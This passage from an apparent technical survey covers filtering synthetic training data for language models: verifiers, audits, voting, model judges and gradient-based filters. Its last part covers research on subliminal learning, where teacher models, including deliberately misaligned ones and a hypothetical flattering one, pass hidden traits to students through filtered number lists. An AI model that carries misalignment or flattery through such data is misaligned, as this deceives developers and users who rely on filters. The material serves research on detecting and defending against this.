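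The remedy estimates the term that verifiers leave out, which is the probability of the answer given the request alone. It adds a bonus if the answer passes at least one constraint and this probability lies between two reference values. The lower value is the probability of the original model's answer to the request with constraints, and the upper value is the probability of its answer without them. Answers above the upper value get no reward, because repetitive text is also highly probable. With this reward, constraint satisfaction reached 34.64% and quality stayed at 4.59. The same measure could screen synthetic data without a judge, though the model would have to read every example once.

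### Unit tests and known answers

For code and maths, a verifier can check the answer itself as well as its form. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. For one of Olmo 3's coding datasets, QwQ generated up to 16 answers per problem, and Ettinger and colleagues filtered them with tests generated by GPT-4.1.

Tests detect only the errors that their inputs trigger. If the task is to return the largest number in a list and the tests are [1, 2, 3] and [5], a program that returns the last number passes both. If the model that writes the tests gets an expected result wrong, the filter rejects every correct program and may keep one that makes the same mistake.

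Weak tests do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose 5% of wrong programs pass the tests, and the teacher generates 16 programs per problem. On an easy problem where 80% of its programs are correct, an average of 12.8 correct programs and 0.16 wrong ones survive, so 99% of the kept programs are correct. On a hard problem where 2% are correct, an average of 0.32 correct programs and 0.78 wrong ones survive, so only 29% are correct. A developer who looks only at the overall error rate would miss this, because the easy problems supply most of the data.

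To check a response against a known answer, the code extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the reference. Tulu 3 uses exact matching on the extracted answer to reward its models on two sets of maths problems. Exact matching rejects "0.5" if the reference is "1/2", and "1,000" if the reference is "1000". The verifier for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning normalises the answer, then compares it with the reference using SymPy, a Python algebra library that can recognise that two expressions are equal.

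Algebraic comparison can also accept wrong answers. If the task is to factor x² − 5x + 6, the reference is (x − 2)(x − 3), but an output that repeats x² − 5x + 6 also passes because the two expressions are equal. A developer can require a particular form for such questions or leave them out.

Answer extraction can fail even when the answers are correct, sometimes completely. In one Olmo 3 experiment, a model trained on data containing chat control markers began to write them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. A version with ordinary text in place of the markers scored 46.02. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the parser. A filter with the same fault would discard every correct answer, so a pass rate near zero is a reason to inspect the verifier first.

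Both methods need something to compare with, either tests or a reference answer. When a task has neither, some pipelines use the majority answer from several attempts, which measures agreement rather than correctness.

### Constraints that need a judge

Standard verifiers don't cover most of the constraints users set. In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) collected real, non-coding requests to AI assistants and split them into individual constraints. Only 6.3% of the constraints belonged to one of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of the types never occurred. Code could check a larger share, since IFEval doesn't include every type of constraint that a program can verify. But some constraints require judgment. One user wanted a funny, mean Twitter post with no hashtags. Code can check for hashtags, but a person or a model has to judge the tone.

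*RECAST* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) uses both kinds of check. It starts from the Tulu 3 constraint examples and derives new constraints from the existing answers. If an answer has three paragraphs, for example, code can add the requirement "write three paragraphs", which the answer already satisfies. For style, tone and the like, a model proposes constraints, and GPT-4o removes those that the answer doesn't satisfy. The resulting 29,939 examples average 13.4 constraints each, of which code can check 4.8. The code-based constraints needed no model calls, and the others cost $70.

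The pipeline then rewrites the instructions to include the constraints, has several models write new answers, and has models vote on the best one. The original answer satisfied each constraint, but the new one might not. Running the code-based verifiers again would guard against this and take little compute.

To test GPT-4o's filtering, human experts judged a random sample of constraints and answers, and agreed with the model 90.1% of the time. How good that is depends on how many of the sampled constraints were satisfied. If 90% were, and the model labeled a random 90% as satisfied, it would still agree with the experts 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In this example it would be (0.901 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.45.

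Ferraz and colleagues measured kappa on a similar task, in which people and models judged 982 constraints, of which 81.4% were satisfied. GPT-4-Turbo, which reasoned before each verdict, reached a kappa of 0.50 against the majority of three human judgements, and two paid annotators reached 0.44 with each other. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the constraints, because people differ about what counts as funny. The model cost $8.30 and each annotator $300. Before any extra training, the small open models they tried were close to useless as judges, with kappas of 0.18 or less.

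Model judges are a poor substitute for code when code can check the constraint. GPT-4 scored only 62.9% when judging IFEval's constraints, all of which a program can check. That score is the average of its accuracy on satisfied constraints and its accuracy on violated ones. Newer models are probably better, but counting words with a program still takes almost no compute.

Judges may also be more lenient than code. On the hardest level of Guo and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied all the code-checked constraints in 20% of its answers and all the judged ones in 68.5%, even though the data contains more judged constraints per instruction. The gap may instead arise because judged constraints are easier to satisfy. But if the judge is lenient, a filter that combines both kinds of check will be much stricter about word counts than about tone.

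## Wrong answers that pass every rule

An example can have all its fields, an allowed label, a normal length and clean text, satisfy every constraint a verifier can test, and still have a wrong answer. The only direct way to find out how often this happens is to read a sample of the examples the filters kept.

### What readers found in filtered data

Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random, and one team member judged one instance of each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct in 58%. All three fields were valid in 54%. Honovich and colleagues read 200 random examples from their core set and put each faulty one into a single category. They found that 56.5% were correct, 4.5% had an incomprehensible instruction, 17.5% had an input that did not match the task, and 21.5% had a wrong output.

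A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so these audits can't show which dataset was better. In both, though, the teacher got roughly three in ten well-formed questions wrong. Honovich and colleagues' sample had 156 examples with a clear instruction and a fitting input, and the teacher answered 113 of them correctly, or 72%. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the same share was at least 68% (54 / 79).

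Honovich and colleagues then had a model rephrase the instructions but reused the existing inputs and outputs, so each wrong answer appears about 3.5 times in the full dataset.

More recent audits mostly find fewer errors. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) reports a hand check of 500 examples that remained after duplicates and obvious mistakes were removed. Of these, 455 (91%) were correct. Of the 45 bad examples, 2 had formatting faults and 43 contained factual errors or invented content.

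*X-Coder* (2026), a dataset of synthetic programming problems with solutions and tests, has the audit closest in design to those from 2022. The team read 150 random tasks from the fine-tuning set and found that 90.0% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct solution, and 87.3% had correct expected outputs for their tests. Of the wrong test outputs, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function without saying how to read the input or print the result, which left the expected output empty. Checking for empty fields is simple, but the team added a rule to reject this pattern only after the audit showed it was needed.

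One audit found a higher error rate, but it is also the least reliable. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) had a model judge look for factual errors in 40 training answers. The judge found a clearly false claim in 11 of them (27.5%), and some error in 16 (40%) when slips like a wrong accreditation body were included. No person checked the judge's verdicts, and the sample is so small that the plausible range across both counts is 16% to 55%. A high rate is still believable for this kind of data, because answers full of names and numbers have many chances to be wrong.

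Audits stay small because they are slow. For *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on synthetic tasks, ten annotators inspected 100 tasks that have checkable answers. One task can come with over 100 scoring criteria and 2,000 lines of checking code, and take more than an hour to read. *QUEST* also compared 110 verdicts from the model-written checking code with human verdicts. The code was wrong twice, both times by accepting a wrong answer. Wrongly accepted answers stay in the training data, whereas a wrongly rejected answer can be replaced by generating another.

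### Four kinds of error that rules cannot see

The first kind of wrong answer is a false fact. If a college requires a score of 320, the sentence "The minimum score is 310" has the same length, format and kinds of characters as the true one. A rule compares text with patterns, so it can't tell the two apart. People miss false facts too. In one example from Honovich and colleagues, the clue was a capital city on two continents and the output was "Istanbul, Turkey". They marked the example as wrong because its input lacked a promised list of countries, but they defended the output as a good match for the clue, even though Turkey's capital is Ankara.

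Rules can limit false facts when the answer has to come from a given document. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turns web pages into instruction-answer pairs and requires at least 80% of each answer to be text copied from the page. Code can easily check how much was copied, but not whether the page is right or whether the copied passage answers the question.

An input that doesn't fit its task is also hard to catch. In one example from Honovich and colleagues, the task was to identify the variables a scientist should control in a described experiment. The input gave only a hypothesis about plants and sunlight, and the output was "A". All the fields are present and none is unusually long or short. A rule could reject single-letter answers when the input lists no options, but it would catch few other mismatches.

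A rule that only checks whether a label is in the allowed set will accept a wrong label from that set. Honovich and colleagues give the example of the statement "Santa Claus lives at the North Pole", which the teacher model labeled "False". They count this as an error, though a reader who takes the statement literally might agree with the label. Some of the 43.5% of examples that failed their audit probably depend on similar judgements.

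Flawed reasoning can also lead to a right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A verifier that compares only final answers accepts the solution, and fine-tuning then teaches the model the faulty method along with the answer. *MathDebugger* (2025) sorts the errors in synthetic maths answers into expression, logic and computational errors. A rule can catch some computational errors, because code can recompute a step such as "7 × 8 = 54", but code can't in general check whether one step follows from another.

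Even qualified annotators sometimes disagree about whether an answer is correct. In *MathDebugger*, the annotators' kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.87 on simple problems and 0.76 on challenging ones.

### What the errors cost

To test the effect of better answers, Wang and colleagues kept every instruction and input, had a stronger model (InstructGPT-003) write new outputs, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. When people rated responses to 252 new instructions, this model did 10% better than the version trained on the original outputs.

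This gain is only a rough measure of the harm done by wrong answers. The stronger model replaced the good outputs along with the bad ones, so some of the gain may come from better writing, and the faulty instructions and inputs stayed in. But more data of the original quality would not have produced the same gain. In tests with subsets of different sizes, improvement almost stopped after 16,000 instructions, and the full set has 52,445. A filter that could identify the faulty half of the set could therefore have removed it with little loss in performance.

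Honovich and colleagues' comparison of teachers shows how much the outputs can matter. They trained T5 on 2,000 examples from each of three setups:

| Model that wrote the instructions and inputs | Model that wrote the outputs | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning | GPT-3 without instruction tuning | 4.1 |

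Weaker questions lowered performance by 4.5 points, and weaker answers lowered it by another 40. However, rules can detect the main fault in the GPT-3 outputs. The model often began with the correct answer but then kept going, repeating itself or moving on to other topics. Cutting the text after the answer might have recovered much of the loss, but Honovich and colleagues left that to future work.

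Both teams argue that partly wrong examples are still useful for training. Wang and colleagues note that most of their faulty examples have the correct format or are partly correct. Honovich and colleagues trained T5 separately on 64,000 of their examples, over 40% of which were presumably faulty, and on 64,000 examples from a human-made collection. On test tasks from that collection, T5 scored 51.9 with the synthetic data and 54.0 with the human data. On LMentry, a test of basic language skills, the synthetic data gave the higher score, 42.0 to 34.6.

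That is good evidence that a model can learn from noisy data, but it comes from students that had barely learned to follow instructions. A wrong answer in the right format still teaches such a student that a question about a review calls for a one-word label. A student that already knows this but still needs to learn which label is right gains nothing from the same example and may get worse. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with random labels, described later, tests this more directly. An audit also can't measure harm from data that contains no visible error.

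### Answering the question again

The cheapest way to look for wrong labels is to label each row again without showing the labeller the intended label. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) does this for short customer messages and keeps a row only if the two labels match.

Suppose 10 of 100 messages in a two-label task don't fit their intended label, and the second pass is right 90% of the time. It keeps 81 of the 90 good messages and 1 of the 10 bad ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the second pass repeats half of the first model's mistakes, it keeps 5 bad messages and the error rate is 5.8%. The second pass works better when it makes different mistakes from the first, which is a reason to use different models. The paper estimates the remaining label error in its test data by comparing the labels with those of a model from another family.

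Some wrong labels usually survive filtering. *PADMÉ* (2026) is a method for making pairs of examples in which one is meant to be better. Filtering its pairs raised agreement between the intended label and the majority of three human annotators from 73.3% to 84.6%. The annotators also agreed with each other more on the remaining pairs, so the filters had removed some debatable pairs along with the wrong ones.

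For questions with a single short answer, a pipeline can take a vote. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, had Qwen3-4B study two example questions, reason about what made them good, write a new question and solve it. The model then answered the new question several more times without the notes it had made while writing it. If the most common answer differed from the original one, they dropped the question. They compared this filter with two others:

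| Filter | Examples kept | Average score | Average score with 893 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5,000 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| the most common answer has at least half the votes | 4,034 | 55.1 | 53.1 or 52.7 |
| a reward model rates the answers | 2,419 | 56.2 | 52.7 or 53.1 |
| the most common answer matches the original | 2,926 | 57.2 | 54.2 |

The score is an average over three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. Two of the paper's tables give the middle two results in the last column with the labels swapped.

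This experiment is more convincing than most because every training set in the last column has the same size. Filtering by vote added 3.3 points there, and 893 filtered examples did better than 5,000 unfiltered ones. But more than half of the 4.2-point gain on the larger sets came from one benchmark of competition problems, AMC 23, where the score rose from 62.2 to 72.3. The students were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards an answer that matches the stored one. A wrong stored answer penalises every correct attempt, so the benefit of removing it may be larger than in supervised fine-tuning.

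Improving the answers helped more than filtering them. When the model wrote questions and answers without reasoning first, only 646 of 5,000 passed the vote, and filtering raised the average from 42.7 to 45.1. Having the model reason out the answers raised the average to 49.5 without any filter. When a weaker model that had not been tuned to follow instructions supplied the answers, requiring half the votes changed the average by between −0.7 and +2.1 points.

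Voting fails on questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Suppose that on 90% of questions, a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are scattered over many different answers. On the other 10%, it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time. With 15 votes, the most common answer is almost always right on the first group and wrong 95% of the time on the second. Filtering raises the overall share of correct answers from 75% to about 92%, but 98% of the answers it keeps from the second group are wrong, up from 70% before filtering.

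Voting also drops questions that are merely hard. Yu and colleagues accept this, since they treat a mismatch as a sign that either the answer is wrong or the question is too difficult. Because voting compares only final answers, it can't detect flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

### Model judges

Voting needs short answers that code can compare. For essays and advice, developers usually have a model score each example. Patel and colleagues use a judge with 3.8 billion parameters to rate each instruction-answer pair from 1 to 5, and they keep pairs that score at least 4.

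They measured the effect by training models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on judged and unjudged data, with the same number of tokens in each. This was pre-training rather than fine-tuning. The results for their two source collections were:

| Benchmark | Smaller collection: unjudged | Smaller: judged | Larger collection: unjudged | Larger: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval (answers compared with a reference) | 30.1 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
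| MixEval, hard questions | 20.2 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101 (a model's rating out of 10) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| AlpacaEval (share of direct comparisons won) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 61.4% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that judging improves performance overall, especially on AlpacaEval. That holds for the larger collection, but on the smaller one the judged version lost the direct comparison. Scores on questions with reference answers hardly changed. The clearest gains came on MT-Bench-101 and on the larger collection's AlpacaEval comparison, where another model grades the answers without a reference. Perhaps the judge mostly selected the style that model graders prefer. It may also have had few false facts to find, because the answers were mostly copied from web pages.

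Yu and colleagues used a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, to filter open-ended instructions. They generated several responses to each instruction and took the lowest score as the instruction's score. A single cut-off for all instructions changed the mix of topics, because some topics get higher scores than others regardless of quality. So they generated 32 instructions from each prompt and kept the best one. The average win rate rose from 53.9% to 54.7%, a small gain for discarding 31 of every 32 instructions. The same kind of filter raised the result for human-written instructions from 46.8% to 50.7%, which they attribute to the human data being noisier.

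A model used as a judge can't reliably catch a false fact if it makes the same error itself. Its mistakes are also harder to find than a rule's, because a score of 3 out of 5 comes without a reason.

### Filters that watch the student learn

Two methods from 2026 use signals from the student's own training instead of a second model's opinion.

Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, start from a set of real examples that they trust. During training, every example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss on that example. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. If R is the average gradient of recent real examples, g is the gradient of a synthetic example and η is the size of the training step, then training on the synthetic example lowers the loss on real data by approximately

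$$\Delta \approx \eta \, (R \cdot g)$$

For a model with two parameters, let R = (2, 1) and η = 0.01. A synthetic example with g = (1, 1) has a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and lowers the real loss by about 0.03. An example with g = (−1, 0.5) has a score of −1.5 and raises the real loss by about 0.015.

The method, called FROST, keeps a whole batch, including any negative scores, if the batch's average score is close to, or moderately above, the recent average. Otherwise it drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the batch and any extremely high scores.

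Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to translate questions into database queries, using 8,659 human-written examples and 34,636 synthetic ones. The model got 57.1% of test questions right with the human examples alone and 64.8% with all the synthetic ones added. When FROST dropped 20.4% of the synthetic data, the model got 65.7%, compared with 64.1% when the same share was dropped at random. FROST's 0.9-point gain over using all the synthetic data is about nine questions on a test of roughly a thousand, so it could easily be chance.

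The share of data dropped is a poor measure of how much of the data was bad. FROST removed almost exactly 20% of the synthetic data. In a variant that discarded whole batches, 80% of the data fell outside the accepted range. A quarter of 80% is 20%, so FROST seems to have routinely removed about a quarter of most batches.

One FROST experiment used labels that nobody could verify, though no language model wrote the data. Training examples for a system that ranks advertisements were generated by guessing which advertisement had led to a purchase. Adding all of these examples to the real data raised the normalised error by 0.211% compared with real data alone. With FROST, the error was 0.096% lower than with real data alone. Randomly dropping examples never brought the error below the real-data level.

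The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the real examples. A wrong synthetic answer passes if its gradient points in the same direction as theirs, and a correct example of a task they don't cover may look useless.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) records the loss of every training example under the original model. In each batch, it skips the examples whose loss has since fallen the most, because the student has already learned them.

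Skipping examples that the student model has already learned does not remove wrong answers, and may favour them. Suppose a batch has three correctly labelled reviews, whose losses have fallen from 1.0 to 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 0.4, and a mislabelled one, whose loss has fallen from 1.5 to 1.4. Skipping a quarter of the batch removes the first review. The mislabelled one would be removed last, because the student has learned it least.

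The aim is a student that can still reach a right answer in several ways. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on maths and code data and tested 18 combinations of training set and benchmark. In 15 of them, the filter raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, by as much as 16.8 points. Results for a single attempt were mixed. After reinforcement learning, the models fine-tuned on filtered data did better on single attempts in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. So a filter can improve a model without making its training data more correct.

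### Cost and blind spots compared

Take 10,000 examples, each with a 100-token prompt and a 400-token output. The checks then differ roughly as follows:

| Check | Extra model work | Wrong examples that pass | Good examples it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | none | any with normal form | unusual but correct text |
| Vote with 16 new answers | writes 64 million tokens | errors the model makes consistently | hard questions |
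| Model judge | reads 5 million tokens | errors the judge shares | styles the judge dislikes |
| Gradient score | scores each example during training | errors that resemble useful data | tasks missing from the real data |
| Change in loss | reads 5 million tokens once, before training | most of them | ones the student has already learned |

If rules run first and remove 20% of the examples, voting takes about 51 million generated tokens instead of 64 million. Rules, votes and judges also produce a dataset that a developer can inspect and reuse for another student. Gradient and loss filters select examples for one student at one point in its training, so they must be run again for a second model, which may then learn from different examples.

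## Hidden traits in data that passes a format check

A careful reader can spot a wrong answer that slips past the rules, but may find no sign of a trait passed on through subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes data that has nothing to do with owls, and a student model trained on that data becomes fond of owls too. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in July 2025. They worked mainly with lists of numbers, which make a good test of rule-based filtering because code can check everything about a list's form.

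### The experiment and its filter

The teacher was a copy of the student's base model with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical exchange. The request lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers of at most three digits, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on.

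A format rule then discards every reply that isn't a clean list. Two later papers spell out versions of it: Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, and Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. A reply passes if it has one to ten whole numbers from 0 to 999, the same separator throughout (comma, semicolon, space or new line), and nothing else except perhaps a final full stop. In Python, this could be:

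```python
import re

LIST = re.compile(r"\d{1,3}((\s*[,;]\s*|\s+)\d{1,3}(\2\d{1,3}){0,8})?\.?")

def passes(text, banned=()):
    text = text.strip()
    if not LIST.fullmatch(text):
        return False
    return not any(int(n) in banned for n in re.findall(r"\d+", text))
```

The original filter removed 23% to 38% of the replies, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Cloud and colleagues then drew 10,000 of the remaining lists for each student, so that all students had the same amount of data.

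The pass rate does not indicate whether a teacher has the trait. In Egan and colleagues' rerun with a different model, the rule removed 7.6% to 9.0% of the lists from nine animal-loving teachers and 10.0% of the lists from a neutral teacher. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

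The student trains on the surviving lists without the system prompt, then answers questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

Number lists alone barely cause such a shift, as training on lists from a neutral teacher shows. In Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, neutral lists raised the probability of the target animal by an average of 0.03 points across five models, compared with 3.0 points for lists from a biased teacher. In another control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the replies, which kept the full set of numbers but destroyed their order. This sharply reduced the effect.

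They also fine-tuned teachers to be broadly misaligned, giving harmful or hostile answers on many topics. For this test they also banned numbers with negative associations, such as 666, which corresponds to the `banned` argument above. The students still became misaligned. *Nature* published the study in 2026. The size of the effect depends on the setup. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned, but they gave misaligned answers less often than their teachers did. Training under an aligned teacher also made a misaligned student better behaved, so good traits can be passed on this way too.

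### Why a rule on form cannot remove the trait

The rule permits 1,000 choices for each number, or 10³⁰ different lists of ten. The trait affects which of these the teacher writes, and how often. If p(x) is the probability that the teacher writes list x, and P is its overall pass rate, then the filtered data contains each permitted list with probability

$$p(x \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{p(x)}{P}$$

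Filtering divides the probability of every permitted list by the same number, so it leaves their relative frequencies exactly as the teacher set them.

For example, suppose a neutral model writes each number 0.1% of the time, and the owl-loving teacher writes 87 slightly more often, 0.15% of the time. In 10,000 lists of eight numbers, the teacher would write 87 about 120 times instead of 80, and each list would look normal on its own. A developer who compared the whole dataset with neutral data might notice the excess, but a harmless change of prompt could cause a similar shift, and the developer couldn't tell from the count that this one was related to owls.

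Why should a few extra 87s make a model like owls? Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let Δ_T be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the list of how strongly each parameter affects the output on a number prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J · Δ_T, and a training step of size η changes the student's parameters by

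$$\Delta_S \approx \eta \, (J \cdot \Delta_T) \, J, \quad \text{so} \quad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta \, (J \cdot \Delta_T)^2 \ge 0$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, where the first mainly controls its liking for owls and the second mainly controls the numbers it writes. If the teacher's update is Δ_T = (2, 1), the gradient of the student's output is J = (0.1, 1) and the learning rate is η = 0.5, then J · Δ_T is 1.2 and the student moves by (0.06, 0.6). Most of this step changes the number parameter, but the owl parameter also moves slightly in the teacher's direction. The proof covers only one small step and doesn't determine how much of the trait the student acquires. It also fails if the student starts from a different base model, because the student's first parameter is then unrelated to the teacher's.

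### What the numbers carry

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete mechanism. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations, and adding it while the model runs pushes the model towards some behaviour. The researchers computed the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt. As the student trained on the numbers, its activations shifted in a direction increasingly similar to the teacher's vector. For students trained on neutral numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

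They also removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned vector removed more than half of the trait. Because some of the trait remained, they acknowledge that one vector isn't the whole explanation.

Their account helps predict which traits pass to a student. Among 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5-7B, four (raccoon, rabbit, giraffe and frog) had vectors that could not make the untrained model prefer the animal, and no student learned to prefer any of those four.

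Researchers disagree about how much of the signal lies in the frequencies of single numbers. Tang and colleagues counted the first number in each of the biased teacher's 10,000 replies, then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently from those counts. Students trained on these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three versions of Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models with a billion parameters. The shuffling result from Cloud and colleagues conflicts with the Pythia result, since their shuffled lists kept at least as much information about frequencies. The larger models they used may rely more on the order of the numbers and how well they fit the prompt.

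The effect isn't confined to numbers. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals while its system prompt told it to love one animal. A model judge discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less for fidelity, and keyword rules removed those that mentioned related words. A second copy of the model then trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases:

| Animal | Rise in preference over a student of a neutral teacher |
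|---|---|
| dolphin | 19.1 points |
| eagle | 11.1 points |
| owl | 3.6 points (not significant) |
| elephant | 2.6 points |
| wolf | 2.1 points |

The evidence is strong for only two of the five traits. The wolf result has a p-value of 0.026, which is weak evidence when it is one of five tests. The dolphin and eagle results are much stronger because they held up in a stricter test in which the sentences insulted the animal. A dolphin-loving teacher that had to paraphrase insults, such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, still raised its student's liking for dolphins by 18.1 points.

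Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. Students trained on answers like these gained 16.8 points in letter counting in one setup and 32.5 in another, where accuracy reached 59.8%. A control student trained on the untuned model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

### The dispute over LoRA

LoRA is a cheap fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to each:

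$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the update. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that trait transfer rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

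Feng and colleagues argue that transfer rose and then fell with rank because the learning rates used were too low for low ranks. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. They chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, so these figures are closer to the maximum than to what a typical developer would see.

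However, they don't accept that LoRA itself is the cause. They see low rank as one form of regularisation, which is anything that limits how freely training can change a model. At rank 256, students barely acquired the trait from 10,000 lists unless training penalised large weight changes. More unique lists also strengthened the transfer, but repeating a small set for longer did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia, even with the simplest training algorithm, which Blank and colleagues had found insufficient. LoRA therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far easier to produce.

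The system prompt matters at least as much. Nief and colleagues trained a student at rank 32 on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. When they trained and tested a student at rank 8 under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the rate was 97.9%.

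A simple test can also miss the trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in everyday answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that acquire a trait related to the teacher's, and Nief and colleagues' students of a teacher that preferred wolves often chose the wolverine.

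### Decay over generations

Vo and colleagues tested whether the trait survives when each student model becomes the next one's teacher. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy on numbers it generated. They repeated this for ten generations, training each new copy on the previous one's numbers, so only the first model was trained on text about owls.

The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teacher to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These figures pool three chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because the teacher's lists passed the filter at a high rate, so an average teacher might transmit the trait less strongly. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly text, and too few lists passed the filter to transmit the trait. A format filter can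 therefore block a trait by accident if it leaves almost no data.

A model can pass a behavioural test and still contain the trait being tested for. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. Adding the students' own shift to the untrained model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers without any system prompt.

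### How far the effect reaches

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different base models, and *Beyond Owls* reports the same result for letter counting. A Nemotron student of the Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, even though training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

Tang and colleagues have the strongest evidence that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted how many liked the target animal more than every control student did:

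| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

These shares are all well above chance, but transfer between different models is usually tiny. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

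Hidden traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and filters remove any answer that refers to its favourite subject, such as the United Kingdom. Feng and colleagues note that the remaining data often keeps faint traces of the preference that people and model judges can recognise. A better content filter might catch these traces.

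In a pipeline such as Wang and colleagues', a model trains on its own output, so the teacher and student begin as the same model and there is no obvious trait to pass on. The risk is greater when a developer has prompted or fine-tuned the teacher in a way that the student should not copy. For instance, a company might accidentally train a model to flatter users, then have it write maths solutions to train a fresh copy of the same base.

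The experiments make transfer easier than it would be in many real projects, because the teacher's prompt typically tells it to think about the animal all the time and all the training data comes from that teacher. Vo and colleagues list the effect of mixing data from several sources as an open question. Even under these favourable conditions, Yanagisawa and colleagues found an average rise of 3.0 points, with results ranging from a 9.1-point rise for one model to a slight fall for another.

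### Tested defences

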